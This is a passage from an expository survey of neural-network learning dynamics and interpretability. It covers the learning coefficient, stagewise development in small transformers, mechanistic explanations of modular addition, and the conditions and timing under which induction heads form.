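|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A | 10,000 | 115 | 10,115 |
| 100,000 | B | 9,900 | 691 | 10,591 |
| 1,000,000 | A | 100,000 | 138 | 100,138 |
| 1,000,000 | B | 99,000 | 829 | 99,829 |

With 100,000 examples, nearly all the probability lies around A, even though B predicts better, because A has many more settings around it that do almost as well. B's advantage grows in proportion to the number of examples, while A's grows only with the logarithm of that number. B becomes more probable at about 670,000 examples, and the switch is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on $F$. If the two losses were equal, the solution with the lower $\lambda$ would be more probable at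 any large $n$.

### Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian preference?

Large networks are trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows a single path, so a large region of good solutions has no effect if the path never comes near it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) acknowledges that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent. The $n$ in the formula also counts training examples rather than training steps, so the switch from A to B does not correspond to any particular moment in a training run.

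The reply so far comes mostly from measurement. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They sampled weights close to the current ones and averaged how much the loss rose. The curve of $\lambda$ had plateaus, which they used to divide the run into five stages without looking at what the model had learned. They then checked the stages against its behaviour and its attention heads:

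| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | The copying heads formed |
| 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

So the estimates detect real changes inside a network trained by gradient descent, but, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that degeneracy caused those changes. Part of the curve also fits the theory badly, because $\lambda$ fell during the third stage, whereas in the usual Bayesian account, as in the move from A to B, $\lambda$ rises as the loss falls. It also fell late in the training of a second transformer, on a regression task. A drop in $\lambda$ at constant loss would lower the free energy too, but nobody has fully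 explained these stages.

Wang and Murfet went further and used $\lambda$ to change which rule training selects. In trained bracket networks of both types, they estimated how giving each training string more weight would change $\lambda$ for the nesting rule and for the counting rule. More weight on strings such as (()))), which are correctly nested except for two surplus closing brackets, raised $\lambda$ for nesting and hardly affected it for counting. Adding more of these strings should therefore favour counting, even though both rules reject them.

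They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data, using ten seeds and ten orderings. On the ambiguous strings, where a nesting network scores 1 and a counting network 0, the average accuracy was 0.310 with the original data. With the added strings it fell to 0.004, and every network learned to count. A second set of strings, meant to favour nesting, raised the average to 0.497.

Wang and Murfet had chosen the strings behind the second result to raise $\lambda$ for counting, but the strings lowered it for both rules, and lowered it more for nesting. Adding strings also changes the gradient at every step, so the experiment does not isolate $\lambda$ as the cause. Still, the measurements correctly predicted which rule gradient descent would shift towards, and the prediction could easily have been wrong. Wang and Murfet describe the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian preference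 as a hypothesis.

### Flat directions and small changes to the weights

The behaviour of a degenerate solution should also be more robust to changes in the weights. If many directions in weight space leave the loss unchanged, a small disturbance, such as rounding the weights to save memory, has a good chance of doing little harm.

A flat region protects the network's behaviour only on inputs like those in the training data. Moving the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) leaves its output on the training input at exactly 2, but changes its output on (1, 0) from 1 to 1.1. Further training also follows a gradient rather than changing the weights at random, so it may move them straight out of the flat region.

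A long-standing objection to explaining generalisation by flatness is that flatness depends on which weights represent the function. Suppose a network's output is $w_1w_2x$ and its only training example is the input 1 with the target 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every $x$. Adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output for the input 1 from 1 to 1.1 in the first case and from 1 to 2 in the second, and the curvature of the loss in that direction is 100 times greater in the second case. If the same function can have such different curvatures, flatness measured by curvature can hardly explain why the function generalises.

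The learning coefficient avoids this problem. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that $\lambda$ does not change under reparametrisation. In the example, it is ½ at both settings. It depends on how fast the volume of good settings shrinks, and rescaling the weights changes only a constant factor in that volume. But the same property makes $\lambda$ a poor guide to robustness against a disturbance of a given size. Adding 0.1 does more damage at (10, 0.1), even though $\lambda$ is the same there. A measure of robustness can reasonably depend on parametrisation, because the disturbance is a change to particular weights.

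### Watching structure form

A single $\lambda$ for the whole network can show that something changed during training, but not where. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same small language model through training with a finer measurement, which Baker and others had introduced in an earlier study of that model. They made many small random changes to the weights of one attention head and recorded the model's overall loss and its loss on a particular token in a particular text. The head supports the prediction of that token if the changes that hurt the model overall also make the token less likely, and works against it if they make the token more likely. The strength of this relationship is the head's susceptibility for the token.

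The model has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues computed them for 260,000 tokens at four points in training and drew the result with UMAP, which places points with similar values close together on a map. At step 900 the map was a thin band with little order. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the copying heads formed, the band thickened as tokens that complete a repeated sequence moved to one side. The share of variation among these tokens along this axis rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

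The map also contained an unexpected "fin" on the side of the band, made up of spaces that follow a run of other spaces and arranged roughly by the length of the run. The model had apparently learned to count spaces, probably with many heads at once, though Wang and colleagues could not explain how. UMAP can distort distances, so they relied on large features that remained when its settings changed. The fin may be largely due to the tokenizer, which often treats a space as a separate token. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied susceptibilities to a model with 14 million parameters and found responses to hundreds of patterns, so the method is not limited to the smallest models.

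Wang and Murfet tested whether the repeated sequences were responsible for the copying heads by retraining the small model four times at each of several settings. When they removed from the loss the tokens most strongly associated with copying, the copying heads almost entirely failed to form. When they gave those tokens four times the weight, the heads formed sooner, and models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

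Wang and colleagues also compared four seeds. The layout of the map was very similar in all of them, including the fin and the separation of the copying tokens, but different heads did the copying. In the second layer, whose eight heads are numbered from 0, the copying heads were 6 and 7 in the first seed, 0 in the second, 6 in the third, and 1 and 3 in the fourth. The fin's tokens broke away from the main band partway through training in the first two seeds but not in the other two. Wang and colleagues had studied only the first seed closely and do not know why.

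## A case explained from training to output: modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. The sum of $x$ and $y$ modulo $p$ is the remainder when $x + y$ is divided by $p$, so with $p = 23$, adding 15 and 12 gives 4. A small network trained on some of the possible pairs can learn to answer all of them correctly. Researchers can explain in detail both how the trained network computes its answers and how training produced that computation.

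### The first network taken apart

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022. They trained small transformers on arithmetic, and accuracy on new examples often rose sharply long after the networks had fitted their training data. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo $p = 113$, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

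The network represented each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. This places the numbers on a circle, and the frequency $k$ is how many times they go round it as $a$ runs from 0 to $p - 1$. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its attention and MLP layers combined the values for the two inputs $a$ and $b$ through the standard identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. With $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$, the first of these is

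$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

For each of the five frequencies $w_k$, the output layer then scored each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. The five cosine waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Ablating any one of the five frequencies in the output scores raised the loss substantially, while ablating everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

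Nanda and colleagues also followed these frequencies through training, using two losses as progress measures. Restricted loss measures the network's error with only the five key frequencies kept in the scores, so it falls as the wave algorithm starts to work. Excluded loss measures the error on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

| Epochs | Phase | What happened |
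|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss fell, but the network did not yet use the key frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly dropped |

So the sudden improvement came after the network had already formed the circuit that produced it. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they can only be calculated after training and cannot predict when the improvement will come. They also do not explain why training produces waves.

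### One wave per neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, addressed that question with a simpler network. It has no attention, only 512 hidden neurons, and $p$ is 23. Neuron $m$ has 23 input weights $\theta_m$, one for each number, and 23 output weights $\xi_m$, one for each possible answer. It adds the input weights for $x$ and $y$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and contributes to the score of each candidate $j$:

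$$f[j] = \sum_m \xi_m[j]\;\sigma(\theta_m[x] + \theta_m[y])$$

The weights start out random. After training on all 529 pairs, they follow cosine waves almost exactly:

$$\theta_m[j] = \alpha\cos(\omega_k j + \phi), \qquad \xi_m[j] = \beta\cos(\omega_k j + \psi), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{2\pi k}{23}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the heights of the waves, and the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ set where they peak. Each neuron has a single frequency $k$, the same for its input and output weights, and its output phase is twice its input phase. There are 11 distinct frequencies, since $k$ and $23 - k$ describe the same wave, and all 11 occur among the neurons. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases spread evenly around the circle. The heights are nearly equal throughout the network.

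He and colleagues trained the network with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, but analysed it as if each neuron squared its input. To test this substitution, they replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with $u$ or $u^3$. The square can stand in for ReLU because $\text{ReLU}(u) = \tfrac12(u + |u|)$. The contributions from $u$ cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases, leaving those from $|u|$, which, like $u^2$, ignores the sign of $u$.

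With squaring, and with $\psi = 2\phi$, one neuron's contribution works out as

$$a\cos^2\!\tfrac{\omega_k(x-y)}{2}\,\Big[\cos\omega_k(x+y-j) + 2\cos(\omega_k j + 2\phi) + \cos\big(\omega_k(x+y+j) + 4\phi\big)\Big]$$

where $a = \alpha^2\beta$. The first cosine in the brackets is the signal. It peaks at $j = x + y$ whatever the neuron's phase, and this depends on the doubled phase: with any other $\psi$, the peak would shift by $2\phi - \psi$. The other two cosines are noise, and their peaks depend on $\phi$.

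The spread of phases removes this noise. For example, suppose three neurons have the same frequency and input phases of 0°, 60° and 120°. The angles $2\phi$ are then 0°, 120° and 240°, and the angles $4\phi$ are the same three in a different order. Three equal waves spaced 120° apart sum to zero, so both noise terms vanish, while the three signals reinforce each other. Two neurons at 0° and 90° would cancel the $2\phi$ term but double the $4\phi$ term.

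### Working out 3 + 5

What remains after this cancellation is the signal multiplied by $\cos^2\tfrac{\omega_k(x-y)}{2}$, which depends on the distance between the inputs. Expanding the product gives, for $N$ neurons of frequency $k$,

$$aN\Big[\tfrac12\cos\omega_k(x+y-j) + \tfrac14\cos\omega_k(2x-j) + \tfrac14\cos\omega_k(2y-j)\Big]$$

The network adds this up over all 11 frequencies. The cosines of $\omega_k z$ sum to 11 if $z$ is a multiple of 23, because every wave is then at its peak, and to −½ for any other whole number $z$. The scores for $x = 3$ and $y = 5$ follow, in units of $aN$:

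| Candidate | From $x+y$ | From $2x$ | From $2y$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 5.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 5.25 |
| 6 | −0.25 | 2.75 | −0.125 | 2.375 |
| 10 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 2.75 | 2.375 |
| Any other | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

The correct answer gets the highest score, but the network also produces false peaks at twice each input. For inputs 3 and 5, when $aN = 1$, softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 85% for 8 and nearly 5% each for 6 and 10. When $aN = 2$, the correct answer gets over 99%. Larger weights therefore leave the false peaks in the scores but give them very little probability.

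These numbers are exact only for an idealised network that has the same number of neurons $N$ at every frequency, the same $a$ for every neuron, and phases that cancel perfectly. The trained network can only approximate this because its 512 neurons do not divide evenly among 11 frequencies.

He and colleagues also built networks of 128 neurons directly from the formula and varied the diversity of the neurons' frequencies and phases. With every frequency present, the loss was about $10^{-14}$. With only one frequency, it was 1.64, because on a single circle the neighbour of the correct answer scores 96% as high as the correct answer. When every frequency was present but the phases were confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a uniform guess.

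### How random weights turn into waves

Any list of 23 numbers can be written as a constant plus 11 waves, one for each frequency. A neuron's random starting weights therefore contain a little of every frequency, and an explanation of how the trained weights arise has to show why only one frequency is left at the end of training.

For one frequency in one neuron, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the heights of its input and output waves, and let $D = 2\phi - \psi$ be its misalignment, the amount by which the output phase misses twice the input phase. He and colleagues derived how these change under gradient descent while all the weights are small:

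$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\Big(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D$$

These equations involve no other frequency, because products of waves with different frequencies average to zero over the full set of pairs. They also leave out the other neurons, because when the weights are small, the output probabilities stay nearly uniform whatever those neurons do.

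The last equation pulls $D$ towards zero, which produces the doubled phase. Under the other two, a wave grows faster the better aligned it is and the taller it already is. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron start at the same height, one perfectly aligned and the other 60° out. By these equations, the second has grown about fivefold when the first has grown tenfold, and only about ninefold when the first has grown a hundredfold. The slower frequency never shrinks in this example, but it soon makes up a negligible part of the neuron.

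Kunin and colleagues described a similar race between neurons, but here the race is between frequencies inside a single neuron. When He and colleagues tracked all 11 frequencies in a neuron, the one that won had started out comparatively tall and well aligned. The equations explain why each neuron ends up with only one frequency, and the random starting weights determine which one it is.

The evidence for the different parts of this account varies in kind:

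| Claim | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Each trained neuron has one frequency and a doubled phase | Observed | ReLU networks trained on all pairs |
| Such neurons together give the correct answer | Proved | Squared activation; exact balance of frequencies, heights and phases |
| A neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it, and its phases align | Proved for early training | Squared activation; all pairs; continuous gradient descent; very small starting weights |
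| The best-aligned frequency wins | Proved for early training, with high probability | As above, but with several frequencies of equal starting height |
| A taller starting wave also has an advantage | Observed | Simulations with different starting heights and alignments |

The phases stay evenly spread for a related reason. He et al. proved that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, input phases that start uniformly random remain uniform after alignment.

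The proofs cover the early stage of training, when the weights are still close to their starting size, but they don't show how the network gets from there to the balanced state that the score formula assumes. The squared activation is a poor choice for training, since a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest and dominate the output. ReLU trains reliably, but it lets some of a neuron's frequency leak into multiples of that frequency. The leak is small because the push towards a multiple falls off as the square of that multiple, so three times the original frequency gets roughly a ninth of the push.

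### Memorising before generalising

Training on all 529 pairs leaves none for testing generalisation, so He and colleagues ran a separate experiment. They trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0 and observed three stages.

In the first stage, which lasted until about step 2,200, the network memorised its training data. Test accuracy reached about 70%, but this overstates how well the network generalised. The network adds the input weights for $x$ and $y$, so it cannot tell (3, 5) from (5, 3), and about 72% of the test pairs should have their mirror image in the training set. It failed completely on the remaining test pairs. By about step 1,000 it had fitted the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero, and it learned those later.

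By the end of this stage, one frequency stood out in each neuron, with noise at the other frequencies. In the second stage, the loss gradient kept enlarging the dominant frequency while weight decay pruned the rest, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so low that weight decay dominated. The weights shrank, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

These stages do not match the phases that Nanda and colleagues found. In their transformer, the weights shrank while the circuit formed, and test loss dropped in the final phase. In the simpler network, the weights grew and test loss dropped during the second stage. The two experiments differ in architecture, share of training pairs and strength of weight decay, so when changes happen in one run is a poor guide to when they happen in another. In both experiments, weight decay removed the parts of the solution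 that did not generalise.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, give weight decay a more precise role, as a threshold that a frequency must pass in order to grow. They studied a similar network with separate input weights for the two numbers, which gives each frequency three waves per neuron. In the simplest case, the three waves are aligned and have the same height $u$, and

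$$\frac{du}{dt} = Cu^2 - \lambda u$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $C$ is a positive constant. The wave grows if $u$ starts above $\lambda/C$ and dies away if it starts below, so doubling the weight decay doubles the height a wave needs to survive. Most neurons in their experiments did shrink towards zero, and those that grew had a clear dominant frequency.

They also trained the network at four strengths of weight decay on 80% of the pairs, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels, including the random ones, and got every held-out pair wrong. At 0.0001, it memorised the random labels but still answered nearly all the held-out pairs correctly. At 0.0005, it generalised well and ignored the random labels, and at 0.001, training failed. Since only the weight decay changed between these runs, they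 are better evidence of its effect than the curves from any single run. The threshold comes from equations for small weights, so it may not hold exactly later in training.

### Learning while the loss stands still

Nanda and colleagues found a circuit forming while the training loss was flat and close to zero. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, showed that the same can happen when the loss is flat but still high. They trained 20 networks with $p = 31$ and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they fixed before the runs began. Throughout this window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

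During this time, the share of the hidden neurons' variation that depended only on the sum of the inputs rose from about 2% to nearly 12%. Even in the network with the largest possible margin, this share is 40%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs by update 6,500, while the network's own output layer took until at least update 9,631. The hidden features could therefore support the general rule some 3,000 updates before the network's answers reflected it.

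The training method helps explain how the loss could stay flat. Apart from weight decay, every update had a fixed length, however small the gradient, so the weights kept moving. When the researchers used a more ordinary gradient direction in deeper networks, the loss kept falling while the networks generalised. The accompanying theorems prove that learning can continue on a flat loss, but the proof covers only specially constructed starting weights. Random starting weights produced the same effect in experiments, though nobody has proved that they lead to the conditions the theorems require.

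### Clocks, pizzas and a common algorithm

Networks trained on modular addition commonly arrange the numbers on a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found this, and notes that the last layer usually becomes organised before the input representations settle. But networks with the same circles could still process them differently.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that they do. They trained transformers with $p = 59$, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to the same value for every token. They concluded that the first kind multiplies the values for the two inputs and so adds their angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. This is the clock algorithm. The second kind averages the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the disc the average falls in, which they named the pizza algorithm.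 The resulting scores for a candidate $c$ are

$$\text{clock: } \cos w_k(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. A prime $p$ has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause similar errors. Using several circles reduces these errors, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. A fixed-attention network had 32.8% accuracy with only one circle and 91.4% with three. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

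*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim that small changes in design lead networks to learn different algorithms for addition. If they did, there might be little hope of finding general explanations of larger networks. The researchers took one "clock" and one "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined all the neurons of a given frequency together, just before the nonlinear step. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the input pairs formed the same disc, which is the shape that averaging produces. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

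Their evidence is strong for this stage of the computation, where the two algorithms should differ, but it does not show that the networks are identical in every respect. Zhong and colleagues had measured how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning less dependence, they got 0.17 for their pizza example and 0.85 for their clock example. The network that He and colleagues analysed is closer to a pizza, since each neuron's contribution includes the square of the pizza's distance factor. That factor produces the false peaks at 6 and 10.

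McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a more abstract description that covers all these networks. It draws on the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a number to be recovered from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the one number that all the cosets share.

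A prime such as 23 has no smaller divisors to use in this way, but a wave can narrow the answer approximately. A wave of frequency 5 that peaks at 0 is 96% as high at 9 and 14, but only 20% as high at 1. It picks out 0, 9 and 14 as a group, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. A wave of another frequency picks out a different group, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to all the groups.

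This view also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. By their theorem, when $p = 113$, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a clear lead over every other answer. If each frequency contributes a wave of height 1, a clear lead is one greater than a tenth of the number of frequencies. For a modulus of a million, 13 frequencies are enough, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

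The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of its 56 possible frequencies, which fits this prediction, while the network that He and colleagues studied used all 11 of its possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every frequency, but that adding either a trainable embedding or more layers reduces the number to a handful, though they do not know why.

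Modular addition belongs to a wider family of tasks based on groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Another task in the family is combining two reshufflings of a list into one. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve all such tasks with one algorithm, a generalisation of the clock. Stander and colleagues then analysed networks trained on reshuffling under the same conditions and found that they used cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets are common to all group tasks. They have tested this only on modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues for evidence about reshuffling. The many groups between these two extremes remain unexplored.

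A description this abstract is more likely to fit different networks, but it gives less information about each one. It does not distinguish a disc from other arrangements of the same waves, and it would not have predicted the false peaks.

### Why this task is tractable

With $p = 23$ there are only 529 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one. They also know the exact rule. Adding 1 to an input always shifts the answer by one place, and this symmetry indicates what to look for inside the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues showed that this symmetry in the data is enough to derive the waves before any training, whereas earlier analyses had started from waves already seen in trained networks. They applied the same method to XOR, another exact operation, and the predicted frequency appeared in their experiments. Ordinary text has no known symmetry from which researchers could derive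 candidate patterns in this way.

The equations for growth also depend on the training setup. Frequencies evolve separately because the training data contain every pair equally often, and neurons evolve separately because the weights start out very small. Real data are uneven, and a larger model trains on many tasks at once, so its components may interact from early in training. Nanda and colleagues noted that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that even their small transformer took a lot of manual work to analyse.

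Grokking may be less general than the circuits. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough training pairs, training and test loss fell together, without grokking's long delay. The race between frequencies does not require scarce data, since He and colleagues observed it in networks trained on every pair. In other networks, parts that are not waves could compete in a similar way, with small random advantages at the start growing into a fixed division of labour.

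## How copying circuits form in language models, and what depends on chance

In modular addition, the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with, but the trained networks still give the same answers. Copying in language models is similar. Transformers with two or more layers learn early in training to continue a sequence that has already appeared in their context, but the attention heads that do this differ from run to run. For some other abilities, chance determines whether a model acquires them at all.

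### Two heads in sequence

Researchers call the head that completes the copy an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens repeated twice. When a token appears again, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability that the model will output that following token next. The sequence is random so that a model cannot succeed by remembering which words usually go together.

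As in the two-layer copying example, an earlier head has already marked each position with the token before it. After the model reads A B C A, the residual stream holds these records:

| Position | Token | Record added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | preceded by A |
| 3 | C | preceded by B |
| 4 | A | preceded by C |

To score an earlier position, a head compares a query, computed from the current position, with a key, computed from the earlier one. At position 4, the induction head's query represents the token A. Its keys represent the recorded predecessors, so the best match is position 2. The head then copies position 2's own token, which is B. If $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, the score for attending from $i$ to $j$ is roughly

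$$s_{ij} \approx q(x_i)\cdot k(x_{j-1})$$

and it is large when the two tokens are the same.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) supports this division of labour with an ablation on a small transformer trained to pick the right label from its context. Cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so those heads were not producing the answer directly.

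### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer network, the score $s_{ij}$ can depend on the tokens at $i$ and $j$ and on their positions, but not on the token at $j-1$. The vector at B's position contains no information about A when the head reads it, so the head cannot find the token that followed A.

A one-layer network could still, in principle, encode the whole sequence in its attention averages and compute the answer from them. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that this requires a network whose size grows in proportion to the length of the input. Their proof uses sequences such as 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?, where the correct continuation is the bit that followed the earlier question mark, here 0.

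Suppose Alice knows the bits at the even positions (1, 0, 1) and Bob knows where the earlier question mark is. In a one-layer network, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average to which Alice's and Bob's tokens contribute separately, so Alice can add up her part and send Bob only the totals. These take roughly $hmp$ bits for $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision. Bob adds his part, finishes the calculation and reads off the bit he needs. But Alice does not know which bit that is, so her message must encode all of them, and $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits she knows. A two-layer network can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows as the logarithm of the input length.

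The same limit applies to checking whether brackets are correctly nested, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). But the limit describes how network size must grow with input length, and may not rule out a one-layer network of ordinary size. With 8 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is about 98,000, far more than the number of bits in a context of a thousand tokens. The evidence that one-layer networks fail at practical sizes comes from training experiments. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier ones in which two-layer transformers could learn the task but one-layer transformers struggled to.

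### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads explain much more than literal copying. Language models generally predict late tokens in a text better than early ones, which is called in-context learning. The researchers measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th, and followed 34 transformers through training.

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, which also showed up as a bump in the loss curve. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that altered when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Ablating the heads in small, fully trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. Some of the heads also matched tokens that were similar rather than identical, which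 suggested how the same mechanism could support more abstract tasks.

The evidence was strongest for small attention-only models. For large models it was mainly correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, because many things change during the same stretch of training. Later work has narrowed the claim. Yin and Steinhardt found that different heads, which they call function vector heads, are responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) recount in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Induction heads are still well established as the mechanism for copying.

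### Repeated pairs in the training text

An induction head lowers the loss in next-token prediction only if the text repeats itself. Once "Marie Curie" has appeared in a text, a later "Marie" is likely to be followed by "Curie", and a model that uses this pattern has a lower loss. In Wang and Murfet's retraining experiments, the copying heads almost entirely failed to form when the loss left out the tokens most associated with copying.

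Aoyama and colleagues distinguished two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

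They trained 60 small models on artificial text that followed the word-pair statistics of real English but had controlled levels of frequency and reliability. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. With the two values swapped, they did not, even though repeated pairs made up 9% of the text in both cases. A rule that is usually wrong evidently does not become worth learning by being applicable more often. The fitted boundary between success and failure was

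$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

so text with a frequency of 0.5 needs a reliability of about 0.20, and text with a frequency of 0.01 needs about 0.89.

The boundary does not apply directly to real text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency was 0.17 and the average reliability 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30, but induction heads still formed. Repetition in real text is uneven, and passages with far more of it than average may be enough for the heads to form. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the artificial language had both distinct categories of words and a realistic mixture of common and rare words.

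### Predicting when the heads appear

The same study predicts the timing from two settings that engineers choose before training: the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences in each update, and the context length $C$, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before the heads start to form is approximately

$$U = e^{\alpha} B^{\beta} C^{\gamma}$$

The main fit used 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters and gave $\alpha = 13.26$, $\beta = -0.37$ and $\gamma = -0.62$. The number of parameters made no detectable difference. A second fit used six combinations of batch size and context length, each trained with three seeds, and gave $\beta = -0.47$ and $\gamma = -0.59$. Doubling the context length therefore reduces the number of updates by 35% according to the main fit and 34% according to the second. The estimates differ more for batch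 size, where doubling reduces the number of updates by 23% according to the main fit and 28% according to the second.

The six combinations also show where the formula is less accurate:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates observed (average of three seeds) | Updates predicted by the main fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 16,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,800 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,900 |
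| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,350 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

The reduction of a third is an average, and the effect shrinks as contexts get longer. Between contexts of 64 and 256 tokens, each doubling cut the number of updates by about 42%, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 cut it by only 11%. Increasing the batch size beyond 128 also had little effect. Differences between seeds were much smaller, with standard deviations of roughly 2% to 16%.

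Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed timing, measured in training tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the predicted and observed token counts are both $U$ multiplied by the same $B$ and $C$. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

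Doubling the context length also doubles the tokens in each update, so although the heads form after fewer updates, the main fit implies that they form after about 30% more tokens.

To test whether repetition determined when the heads formed, the researchers kept batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of text chunks that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the heads formed faster once they started and ended up stronger. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no heads formed. Repetition did not significantly change when the heads started to form, so timing seems to depend mainly on how much text the model sees per update. The evidence about timing is weaker, because the comparison covered only a few settings and the correlation between repetition and start time, though not significant, was −0.64.

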